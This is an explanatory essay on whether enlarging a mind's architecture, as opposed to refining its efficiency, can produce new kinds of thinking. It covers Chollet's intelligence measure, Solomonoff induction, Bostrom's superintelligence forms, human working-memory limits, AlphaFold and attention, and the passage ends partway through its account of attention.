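# Can Enlarging a Mind's Architecture, Rather Than Improving Its Efficiency, Produce New Kinds of Thinking?

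## What it means to enlarge a mind rather than refine it

A mind, whether a brain or a computer program, can be improved by refining it or by enlarging it. Refining it means making better use of the structure it already has, as when a student learns a quicker method for the same sums. Enlarging it means expanding the structure itself, so that the mind can hold more at once or work through more stages before it reaches an answer. Researchers disagree about whether enlarging a mind would produce new kinds of thinking or only make the familiar kinds faster and more efficient. Much of the argument about how far and how suddenly machines could surpass people depends on the answer.

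François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing puzzle tests of machine reasoning, argued in March 2026 that intelligence can be improved only up to a limit. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote in a post that Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Early work on a lumpy ball changes it a great deal, later work changes almost nothing, and nobody can make it rounder than a perfect sphere. He thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence as a tower that can always gain another floor.

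The ratio measures how much general understanding a learner gains from its experience. Someone who works out the rules of an unfamiliar card game after watching two hands converts experience into understanding better than someone who needs two hundred. This is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and Chollet has given it a formal measure. It has an upper bound because two hands contain only so much information about the rules. Towell identifies the theoretical optimum as Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every explanation a computer could express and favours the shorter ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes an ideal agent of this type called AIXI. Real systems can approach this incomputable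 ideal from below, but no computer can run it. The bound is therefore well founded, but Chollet's further claim that humans are already close to it is much harder to check, because nobody can run the ideal learner and compare scores.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* collects two well-known examples of the view of intelligence as a tower. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, ranked successive models by school grade, from preschooler to smart high schooler, and extrapolated the trend. Altman's version already includes diminishing returns, since each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the total resources by the same factor. But it sets no upper limit on intelligence, and Chollet disagrees on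 that point.

Chollet was already part of this dispute in 2017, when he argued against the "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which an AI designs better AIs in an accelerating loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). By 2026 AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics, yet, as Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* points out, employment and daily life had changed little. Some commentators blame slow institutions, while others suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. That could mean either that extra effort yields less and less intelligence or that extra intelligence does less and less for the world. The ball illustrates the first possibility, and the lack of economic change is not much evidence for it.

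### What a ratio leaves out

A conversion ratio measures how well a mind uses what it takes in, but not how much it can work on at a time. The best argument against Chollet starts from this distinction. Even if he is right about the ratio, and humans convert experience into understanding as well as any learner could, they could still be limited by how much they can consider at once. A perfectly efficient learner with room for four ideas will miss a pattern that appears only when forty are side by side. More room would change which problems that learner could solve without changing its ratio.

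Five capacities are candidates for this kind of growth. Working memory is the capacity to hold information and relate it to other information during a single piece of thinking. Temporal integration is keeping goals, facts and partial results consistent over a long stretch of work, as an engineer must do on a bridge that takes six years to build. Abstraction depth is the number of levels of concepts built on other concepts that a mind can use. For example, compound interest rests on multiplication, which rests on addition. Multi-constraint search is looking for a solution that must satisfy many interacting requirements at once, as in a school timetable, where moving one class can affect several others. Self-monitoring is detecting errors and uncertainty in one's own thinking and acting on them.

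According to the argument, these capacities are sizes, and a size has no point of perfection. However many items a mind can relate, there is a larger number. The capacities also depend on each other. A planner who can consider thirty requirements at once gains little from it if she loses track of her reasoning after an hour, so growth in several capacities together might help more than the same growth in one.

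Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that increase with computing power in ways a brain cannot match, such as processing speed and working memory size, and they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. They are just as firm that a superintelligent system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, because physics and the inherent difficulty of some problems would still limit it. Their work gives some support to the claim that machine intelligence has no obvious ceiling, but not to the stronger claim that it has none.

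Chollet replies that speed, memory and recall are separate from intelligence, and that people can mostly get these advantages through tools such as calculators, databases and notebooks. Such tools are external memory, which stores information outside the mind for later use. Towell objects that a notebook can store any number of items without increasing how many its owner can relate to one another at once.

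The case for the five capacities has two weaknesses. First, self-monitoring is hard to describe in terms of size. A mind that catches nine in ten of its mistakes can improve only until it catches them all, which looks more like refinement than enlargement, although a larger mind could attempt harder work and so have more kinds of error to catch. Second, bigger may not always be better. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that the narrow channel through which people communicate forces them to form deep models of the world and layered abstractions. A machine that can take in and put out information at enormous speed may not face this pressure, and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

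### Neural networks, in plain words

Most of the machine evidence on these questions comes from neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers by passing them through a series of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights, together with a few similar adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. A large language model has many billions of parameters, whereas a straight line on a graph has two, its slope and its height.

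Training sets these values automatically. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output falls from the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes the trained network as a big curve fitted to a large dataset, closer to a database than to a reasoner, and expects it to struggle with anything truly new.

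A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The system adds the predicted token to the text and runs the network again. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The model can't use text outside the window unless a tool brings it back in. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out and then reads back as input. For example, a model asked for 17 times 24 can try to produce 408 immediately, but then it has to do all the arithmetic in one pass through the network's layers. Or it can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, and then add those two numbers, which are now part of its input.

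### Refinement, expansion and redesign

A mind's architecture is the structure in which it computes: the size of its memories, the number of processing stages, and how its parts connect. *Beyond "Is AI Intelligent?"* treats intelligence as a property of architectures, but defines architecture more broadly to include motives and layers of control. The narrower definition is enough to distinguish three kinds of improvement.

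Refinement means getting better results from an architecture whose sizes and parts stay the same. The standard example is a better training procedure, which changes the values of a network's parameters but leaves its layers and number of parameters the same. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* attributes most of the recent progress in AI to this type of work, above all to more and better training data. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model attempts one problem hundreds or thousands of times, a checking program picks out the successful attempts, and training makes those more likely.

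Chollet's ball does not apply straightforwardly here, because training can make a model far more skilled without making the learning process more efficient. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay expresses doubt that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. It estimates that a person meets around 200 million tokens' worth of words before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that the ideal agent should be compared with a network plus its training algorithm, since the ideal agent is a learner and a finished model is the product of learning. If both are right, the machine ball is still lumpy, and refinement has a long way to go in machines even if it has nearly finished in people.

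Expansion means increasing one or more capacities of an existing architecture without adding new kinds of parts. For example, lengthening a model's context window can let it process a million tokens instead of 100,000, using the same operations as before. Engineers usually have to train the model further before it uses the longer context well, so expansion seldom happens without some refinement.

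Redesign means adding or replacing parts so that the architecture works differently. Adding recurrence is one example. A language model usually sends each token once through a fixed stack of layers. Recurrence loops the network's internal state back to an earlier point so that it can go through the same layers again, perhaps more often for a harder problem. A redesign need not add parameters, and the redesigned mind can even be smaller than the one it replaces.

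Chain of thought is harder to classify. Teaching a model to reason at greater length doesn't change its size or add components, so by definition it is refinement. Yet the model then performs many more sequential steps than a single pass through its layers allows, with the text it writes working roughly like a loop. A critic could fairly call this indirect enlargement.

In ordinary use, "scaling the architecture" covers both the longer window and the added loop. Towell similarly discusses the effects of a wider mental bottleneck and adds "or a different cognitive architecture" in brackets, as if the two were interchangeable. Treating them as the same makes evidence easy to misread. If a network with a loop solves a puzzle that an ordinary one can't, the success is due to the loop, and the result is no reason to think that a larger ordinary network would have solved it.

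Genewein and colleagues are more careful, listing scaling up existing systems and shifting to a new paradigm as separate possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside large collectives of AI agents and AI that improves itself. But one of their central quantities, "effective compute", mixes enlargement with efficiency. Its yearly growth is the product of three factors, about 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, which comes to 11.25 and is rounded down to 10. The first two factors, 3.75 together, can go toward a larger network, longer training or more copies of the same network. The third comes largely from many small improvements that reach the same performance with less computation. A tenfold rise in effective compute could therefore involve a lot of expansion or very little.

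### Two senses of a difference in kind

Whether expansion produces new kinds of thinking depends on what counts as new. In the strict sense, a larger mind has a new kind of thinking if it can solve problems the smaller one could not solve with any amount of time and external memory. For example, a dog could not use a timetable to work out which train to take if the 9:15 is late, even with unlimited time and paper.

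In the practical sense, the larger mind solves problems that the smaller one could solve in principle, but only with more time or other resources than it could ever have. For example, a person could do each step of the arithmetic behind tomorrow's weather forecast on paper, but at one sum a second, even a trillion sums would take about 32,000 years.

Many apparent leaps in intelligence may be practical ones. Antikythera's *Generality* suggests that the greatest benefit of a big brain may be that it does quickly and in parallel much that would otherwise require slow, step-by-step work. It draws a comparison with *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that have tiny brains but are surprisingly good at planning routes to their prey. An animal that has to work through such a problem in small pieces takes longer, and its prey may escape in the meantime.

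Chollet's point about notebooks and calculators is strongest against a strict difference, because a person with enough paper can follow any procedure a computer can, a result known as universality. It is much weaker against a practical difference, since paper does not make the person any faster. A cognitive regime, meaning a range of capacity within which a mind can handle the same broad kinds of problem, may therefore end where problems take too much time or effort, even if they remain solvable in principle. Genewein and colleagues in effect choose the practical standard. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could pass that test without solving anything that people could never solve.

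### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed an earlier version of the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He grants that bats interpret sonar better than people and that calculators do better arithmetic, but he sets such narrow superiority aside because he is interested in general ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), in which Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against ranking all minds on a single line, quotes this passage. Bostrom then distinguishes three forms that a generally superior mind could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human being and vastly smarter, roughly as people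 are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants.

Running a mind faster or adding more minds can leave each mind's architecture unchanged. Whether a model is copied a thousand times or run on a chip a thousand times faster, each mind has the same working memory and the same layers. Expansion and redesign are attempts to reach the third form, quality superintelligence. Bostrom conveyed what "quality" means mainly by comparison with other animals, and the five capacities can be read as a guess at what it consists of.

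He thought quality superintelligence was the most capable of the three because it could solve problems that the other two could not, in practice, solve directly. He claimed a difference in kind only in this practical sense. Given enough time, he noted, any of the three could build the others, so all of them could eventually solve the same problems indirectly. For example, a fast but otherwise ordinary mind could solve a problem it doesn't understand by building a mind that does.

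## How far a fixed design can be improved

Refining a mind brings diminishing gains only if there is a best possible result to approach, as Chollet assumes in his ball analogy. Whether people are already near that limit depends on what his ratio measures.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on an AI test need not mean that the program is intelligent. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill at chess, for example, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice games. He therefore separates a learner, such as a training procedure, from its product, such as a finished network, and defines intelligence as how efficiently the learner produces the product's skill.

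For a single task, the core of the measure is:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over possible courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope, giving more weight to tasks that matter more.

Skill is the finished product's average score in new situations. The other three terms are amounts of information, which Chollet measures by the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a good solution that would still be missing after combining the learner's starting state with the simplest program that is perfect on the training examples. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if positive", but it fails when −0.1 turns out to be true as well. A longer program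 that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

Priors are the fraction of the solution that the learner contains before training. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives during training, also expressed as a fraction of the solution. Irrelevant data don't count as experience, and neither does repetition of something the learner already knows. But if a slow learner needs to see a fact ten times before absorbing it, that fact counts ten times.

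Suppose a task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and a learner starts with 0.2 of the solution and gets the other 0.8 from experience. The fraction is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. A slower learner with the same start, which needs every piece of information ten times, gets 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 8), or about 0.06. The faster learner has no room to improve on this task. Unless it is lucky, a learner that ends up with the whole solution must have got all of it from its priors and experience, so the two add up to at least about 1. Generalisation difficulty cannot exceed 1, so the fraction cannot exceed roughly 1 either.

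### The ideal learner

Solomonoff induction gives this limit a precise form. Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the theory of program length in the 1960s, imagined a predictor that receives data one bit at a time and considers every program that would output the bits seen so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the programs that output 0 with the total weight of those that output 1. It then discards the programs that got the bit wrong.

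Solomonoff proved that the total error of such a predictor is limited. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data, and let the error at each step be the probability the predictor gave to the wrong bit. The errors over the whole sequence, even an infinite one, add up to at most K ln 2, or about 0.69K. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total error is at most about 693.

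The predictor gives the correct program a starting weight of at least (½)^K and never discards it, so the probability it assigns to the whole true sequence cannot fall below (½)^K. That probability is the product of the probabilities it assigns at each step. Every bad prediction makes the product smaller, so the number of bad predictions is limited.

No computer can carry out the procedure, because it would have to determine which programs eventually output the data, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify the programs that run forever. A computer can approximate the procedure more closely by running more programs for longer, but nobody can calculate how much error remains.

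The minimum amount of data is also inexact, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Chollet notes that lengths in different languages agree only up to a constant. This constant hardly matters over a lifetime of data, but in a puzzle with three examples it can matter more than the examples do.

AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, extends the method from predicting to acting. It considers every computable environment that fits its history, again favouring those with short programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a score for any agent by adding up its expected reward in every computable environment, each weighted by ½ to the power of the length of its shortest program. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. If the reward in each environment cannot exceed 1, neither can the score, so even a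 measure of what an agent achieves can have a ceiling. But each complicated environment carries so little weight that an agent could fail in a trillion of them with almost no effect on its score. Two agents with nearly equal scores near the ceiling can therefore differ greatly in ability.

Returns diminish near the limit because there is less excess data use left to remove. A learner that needs 10 times the minimum data can cut its use by at most 90%, while one that needs 1.2 times the minimum can cut it by at most a sixth.

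### Whether people are near the limit

One of the more direct comparisons between people and an ideal learner uses the "number game". Players see one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept, such as powers of two, and judge which other numbers fit. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and a GPT model with a Bayesian model, which starts from a list of candidate concepts and updates the probability of each as examples arrive. People's answers were closer to the Bayesian model's than GPT's were. People also generalised from a single number, while GPT rarely went beyond that number. However, the Bayesian model is ideal only relative to its starting list, so close agreement shows that people use examples well if they start from those concepts, but not that those concepts are the best starting point.

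Prior knowledge can greatly speed up learning. In a 2018 experiment described in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its familiar cues, for example by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became close to random. Most of their speed on the ordinary version therefore came from knowledge they already had. Chollet's measure puts such knowledge in the denominator, so quick learning in a familiar-looking game is weak evidence of a high ratio.

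Comparisons with machines can't show how close people are to the theoretical minimum amount of text needed for learning either. People learn from at least 50,000 times less text than leading language models, but they could still need a hundred times the minimum.

The size of the gap is disputed. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of it to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about objects, motion and other people, while many networks start from random parameters. The essay also estimates that by age twelve, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading text collection contains.

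In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel replies to that kind of argument that blind and deaf people take in far less sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The essayist Gwern adds in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most sensory input is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. These replies are strong, and the volume of sensation probably explains little of the gap. Patel also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of a model's training, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied good settings for learning and good goals to learn from.

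Brain size is another possible explanation, and it bears directly on enlargement. The brain has far more connections than any network has parameters, and larger networks learn more from each example. Patel tests this idea with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Making N infinite removes the middle term. The data term can then grow by the same amount without raising the error, so the network needs less data. In a network that splits its computation optimally between size and data, the middle term is about 0.8 times the data term, so the data term can grow about 1.8-fold. With the original estimate of 0.28 for β, this reduces the data needed by a factor of 8 or 9, which Patel rounds to ten.

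If the law holds at such sizes, enlarging today's networks would never give them human sample efficiency, and they would need a different way of learning. It is far from certain that the law does hold there, because nobody has trained a network nearly that large on so little data. Gwern suggests that enormous networks, trained in unusually large steps on small, carefully chosen datasets, might suddenly start to generalise as people do. He calls the proposal speculative.

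Gwern also points out that networks look roughly as efficient as people in like-for-like comparisons on small amounts of data. For instance, a trained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, though under Chollet's measure much of this would count as prior knowledge. Systems that start with less knowledge can also learn quickly. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, reached an average score above the human baseline on a set of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. People still beat every system in the comparison on nine of the games, mostly ones that require long exploration before any reward.

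### What the ARC scores leave out

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the kinds of knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry he thinks people are born with.

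Towell supports Chollet's claim that people are near the limit by citing a human score of about 85% on the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1. Towell also says that AI systems score significantly lower, which is no longer true. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle, and in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) it reported 97.5% for Anthropic's model of that name. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026. People averaged about 60% on that set in the foundation's trials, and at least two people solved each puzzle.

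These scores measure skill, which is only one term in Chollet's formula. A person and a model see the same three or four example grids, but the model has also trained on trillions of tokens, perhaps including many similar puzzles. Chollet warned of this problem in 2019, when he wrote that developers can raise a system's skill by giving it unlimited data. A model could overtake people on both tests and still have a much lower ratio. The price per puzzle doesn't correct for this, because it covers running the model but not training it. The scores also can't show that people are near the optimum, since they don't measure how much experience an ideal solver would need.

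### Optimal for which problems?

Towell accepts that people are very sample-efficient but denies that this makes them near-optimal in general. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. For example, among the eight possible three-bit sequences, each pair of opening bits is followed once by a zero and once by a one, so any rule for guessing the third bit is right half the time. Towell concludes that a mind shaped by the problems of ancestral life must be badly suited to others.

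A group that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun uses the same theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the group thinks people feel that their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected that such arguments confuse general intelligence, the ability to learn a very wide range of things, with universal intelligence, the ability to learn everything.

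The theorem limits real methods less than it seems to, because the real world is not an even mixture of all possible problems. Nearly every problem in such a mixture is noise, with no pattern to find. For instance, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 1,000 bits has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. A method can do worse than its rivals on this noise without any practical loss. Solomonoff induction does this by favoring short programs, which works well wherever the world follows fairly simple rules.

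A narrower form of the objection still has some force. Near-optimality is always relative to some range of problems, as Chollet accepts when he ties his measure to a scope. People may be excellent at learning about tools and other people but much worse at learning about the joint behaviour of thousands of chemicals. The theorem cannot show that they are, because it guarantees only that every learner has weaknesses somewhere among all possible problems. Those weaknesses could all be on problems that are just noise, so finding a human weakness that matters takes evidence about real problems.

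### How much machines have left to gain

In AI, refinement still yields gains. Researchers usually measure it by algorithmic efficiency, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in their estimate of effective compute. This matches the rate at which the computation needed to equal AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell. They report that studies of language models found similar or perhaps higher rates.

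Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and found faster gains. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases and reaches about half marks when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Because many models have taken several tests, researchers can use the scale to compare an early model with a recent one even if the two never took the same test, and to estimate how much computation a given level of capability required in different years. Genewein and colleagues put the resulting estimate at about sixfold a year, while Ho and colleagues describe their figures as higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

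Over five years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 243-fold and a sixfold one to 7,776-fold. Both figures are very uncertain, and the higher one depends on treating capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues themselves found that Claude models did better than their scale predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. Genewein and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of about threefold a year for running finished models. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster, by 5 to 13 times a year depending on the study, partly because of price competition.

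All these figures concern computation, whereas Chollet's ratio concerns information, and a network can need less computing every year without needing fewer examples. Networks could also learn from fewer examples, although developers have had little reason to work on this while new text was easy to get. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to write new documents related to ones already in its training collection. Adding these documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original text. The method uses extra computation to reduce the data needed, and according to the essay, most future gains in sample efficiency are likely to come the same way.

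### Efficiency and amount

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has long argued against sudden leaps in AI, gives efficiency the central role in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. By intelligence he means the power to affect the world, which he measures by how much an agent's possible actions now determine what it could observe later. An agent gets this power by learning to predict the consequences of its actions, and such learning takes a lot of computation. Cannell's rough formula limits total intelligence to the smaller of two products:

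- intelligence per operation × operations per joule × joules spent
- intelligence per operation × operations per dollar × dollars spent

A sudden leap would need a huge increase in at least one of these factors. New chips take months or years to arrive, and an AI could not quickly rent or steal thousands of times more computing power than its developers used, because that much probably doesn't exist. The remaining possibility is better software. Cannell compares AI to video games, where programmers exhausted the potential of each new machine within a few years, and nobody will ever run a modern game engine on an old Atari console. He thinks evolution and human researchers have both searched widely for ways to learn and arrived at the same one, neural networks that approximate Bayesian reasoning. A far more efficient method is therefore unlikely to appear suddenly.

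When GPT-4 was among the largest models, Cannell guessed that such networks were "probably about as good as it gets". Gains of three to six times a year suggest there was more room for improvement than this implies. But most of those gains came from many small improvements, which fits his more important claim that progress is largely smooth.

His formula also shows why a limit on efficiency is not a limit on intelligence. Even if nobody could get more intelligence from an operation, or more operations from a joule or a dollar, ten times the energy and money would raise both products tenfold. Similarly, a solar panel's efficiency can't exceed 100%, but a larger panel catches more light.

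The same reasoning applies to Chollet's ratio. A learner that gets everything it can from each book still knows more after a thousand books than after ten. Chollet deliberately leaves computation, time and energy out of his main formula, so two learners with equal scores could differ greatly in what they get done in a day. His definitions also give every finished program a working memory, but the formula has no term for the size of that memory.

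## Working memory and the number of things that can be related at once

Towell argued against Chollet that a notebook helps people store items but not relate them. For example, someone can write down the prices of six phone contracts and still not see which is cheapest when the answer depends on calls, data, travel and contract length together.

### How much people can hold and relate

George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Nelson Cowan argued in a 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, that this figure was too high because people remember more when they repeat items to themselves and combine them into chunks. A chunk is a group that a person remembers as one item. Most Americans, for example, can remember the letters F, B, I, C, I, A, U, S, A as three chunks, FBI, CIA and USA. Cowan collected experiments that made repetition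 and grouping difficult, such as flashing coloured squares on a screen for a fraction of a second and then asking whether one had changed colour. Across these tasks, adults could hold about four chunks, with most averages between three and five.

Whereas these experiments measured how much people can hold in mind, *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005) tested how many variables they can relate at once, using graphs of made-up data on everyday topics. One graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction. A three-way interaction adds another variable, such as icing, so that the difference in the strength of this preference between carrot and chocolate cake is larger when the cakes are iced. To understand it, a reader has to consider freshness, flavour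 and icing together.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all with experience of such data. In each problem, they chose the wording that made a verbal description match a bar graph. Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars. To control for the amount of information, the researchers compared a three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that had the same eight bars in total, and compared four-way with three-way interactions in the same way. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit of what people can relate at once.

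The graphs displayed all the data, so the difficulty was mostly in relating the variables, not remembering them. The University of Queensland's press release *How much information is too much information?* (2005) extended the limit to most people. That claim goes beyond what a small sample and one unusual task can show, but people without the participants' training would probably not have done better.

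People can partly get round the limit by compressing several variables into one, which is called chunking, but this hides the relations between those variables. Speed combines distance and time, so a driver can weigh speed against fuel and traffic without thinking about distance and time separately. But as long as she treats speed as a single quantity, she can't see what would happen to it if the distance doubled and the time stayed the same.

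Small losses of capacity may have large effects. A stroke survivor whose working memory was badly damaged wrote in an online discussion that they could still manage simple problems but could not follow a second level of indirection, where one unknown depends on another. The loss seemed to them far out of proportion to the added complexity. About two weeks into recovery, they reinvented the idea of a list and suddenly felt much more intelligent. This is one person's impression, and the stroke may have harmed other abilities too. If it is accurate, it supports both sides, because a little working memory made a great difference and so did a very simple aid.

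### Patterns across hundreds of variables

Towell imagines a researcher who has 500 variables in her notebook but can relate only seven at a time, a limit he takes from Miller. He argues that she cannot see a pattern that exists across all 500 variables but not within any group of seven, "even with perfect external storage". With a limit of four, she would miss even more patterns.

Towell applies this limit only to deliberate reasoning. In his account, an older and largely unconscious system in the brain recognises faces and controls movement by processing huge numbers of signals in parallel. When this system detects a pattern too complex to put into words, the person has a hunch, like a mechanic who knows that an engine is about to fail but can't say why. If he is right about hunches, people detect some of these patterns but can't state them, check them or build on them. That would still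 be a serious limitation in science, where a hunch is of little use until someone turns it into a claim that others can test.

The parity problem shows a gap in the notebook argument. The task is to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 contains three, so the answer is "odd". Changing any single digit reverses the answer, so a person who knows all but one digit of a random string can do no better than guess. Parity is the kind of pattern Towell describes, because it involves every variable and cannot be detected from any smaller group of them.

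Working out whether a string of binary digits has an even or odd number of 1s takes almost no working memory. A person starts with "even", switches answers at every 1, and ignores every 0. For 1011, the answer goes from even to odd, stays odd at the 0, goes back to even and ends at odd. At each step she relates only two things, the next digit and the current answer, which takes one bit of memory. With a pencil to mark her place, she could finish 500 digits in a few minutes.

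Discovering the rule is much harder. Suppose a researcher has thousands of 500-digit strings, each labeled A or B, and doesn't know that the label depends on parity. She might look for groups of four digits that predict the label. There are about 2.6 billion such groups, so checking one a second would take around 82 years, and any patterns she found would be coincidences. A narrow mind may therefore be able to carry out a procedure that it could hardly have discovered. Towell's argument is much stronger as a claim about discovery than about what people can compute.

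A wider mind might not discover the rule either. A neural network can take in all 500 digits at once, but the usual training method works by gradual improvement, and a partly correct version of the parity rule does no better than guessing. There is therefore almost no indication during training of which way to adjust the parameters. A researcher who already suspects that the label is the parity of some unknown set of digits can find the set with ordinary algebra, because each labelled string gives her one equation. She would need slightly more than 500 strings and tens of millions of simple steps, or roughly a year of nonstop work on paper. Having the right idea matters more here than taking in all the digits at once, and nobody knows how much a larger working memory helps a mind to have the right idea.

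### AlphaFold

Towell's main real-world example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which can bring distant parts of the chain into contact. Towell says that this shape depends on thousands of amino acids interacting at once, and that the problem "cannot be decomposed into 7-variable chunks and recombined". In his view, AlphaFold succeeded because it could process the whole network of interactions at the same time.

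John Jumper and colleagues described the program's design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The program starts from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, the residues there probably touch in the folded shape. The program keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 residues. It updates each entry using the entries that link the pair to a third residue. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C, so an entry that implies otherwise needs correcting. After 48 rounds of updates, another part of the program turns the table into positions in space. The program usually repeats the process a few times, starting from its previous answer.

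This comes close to the decomposition that Towell calls impossible. Each correction relates only three residues, which is within the human limit. The prediction still depends on the whole chain, because after several rounds the entry for two residues also contains information about many others. As with parity, a long series of small steps can capture a pattern that can't be found in any small group of variables.

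AlphaFold performs far more steps than a person could. A protein with 300 residues has 27 million combinations of a pair and a third residue in each round, or about 1.3 billion over 48 rounds. At one combination a second, a single pass through all 48 rounds would take about 41 years, and each combination involves arithmetic on long lists of numbers. AlphaFold is therefore a good example of a difference in kind in the practical sense, but it is not evidence of one in the strict sense.

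Towell adds that scientists worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, and failed. Their failure counts against his explanation, because the supercomputers could already keep track of every atom in a protein. Holding thousands of variables at once was therefore not enough. Success also took a better method and a large collection of known structures to learn from. People with ordinary working memories devised the method, including the use of paired mutations, which researchers had already turned into statistical models about ten years earlier. But the program's millions of parameter values came from training, and no person could have worked them out by hand.

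### Attention and its cost

The context window is the closest thing a language model has to a working memory, and it is far larger than a human's. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long. But a model that can fit a whole novel in its window may not be able to relate all of the novel's parts to one another.

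A mechanism called attention connects the tokens in the window. At each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with that token's own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using these weights, so the best matches contribute most. In the sentence "The parcel would not go through the letterbox because it was too wide", the network can use attention to pass information to "it" mainly from "parcel".

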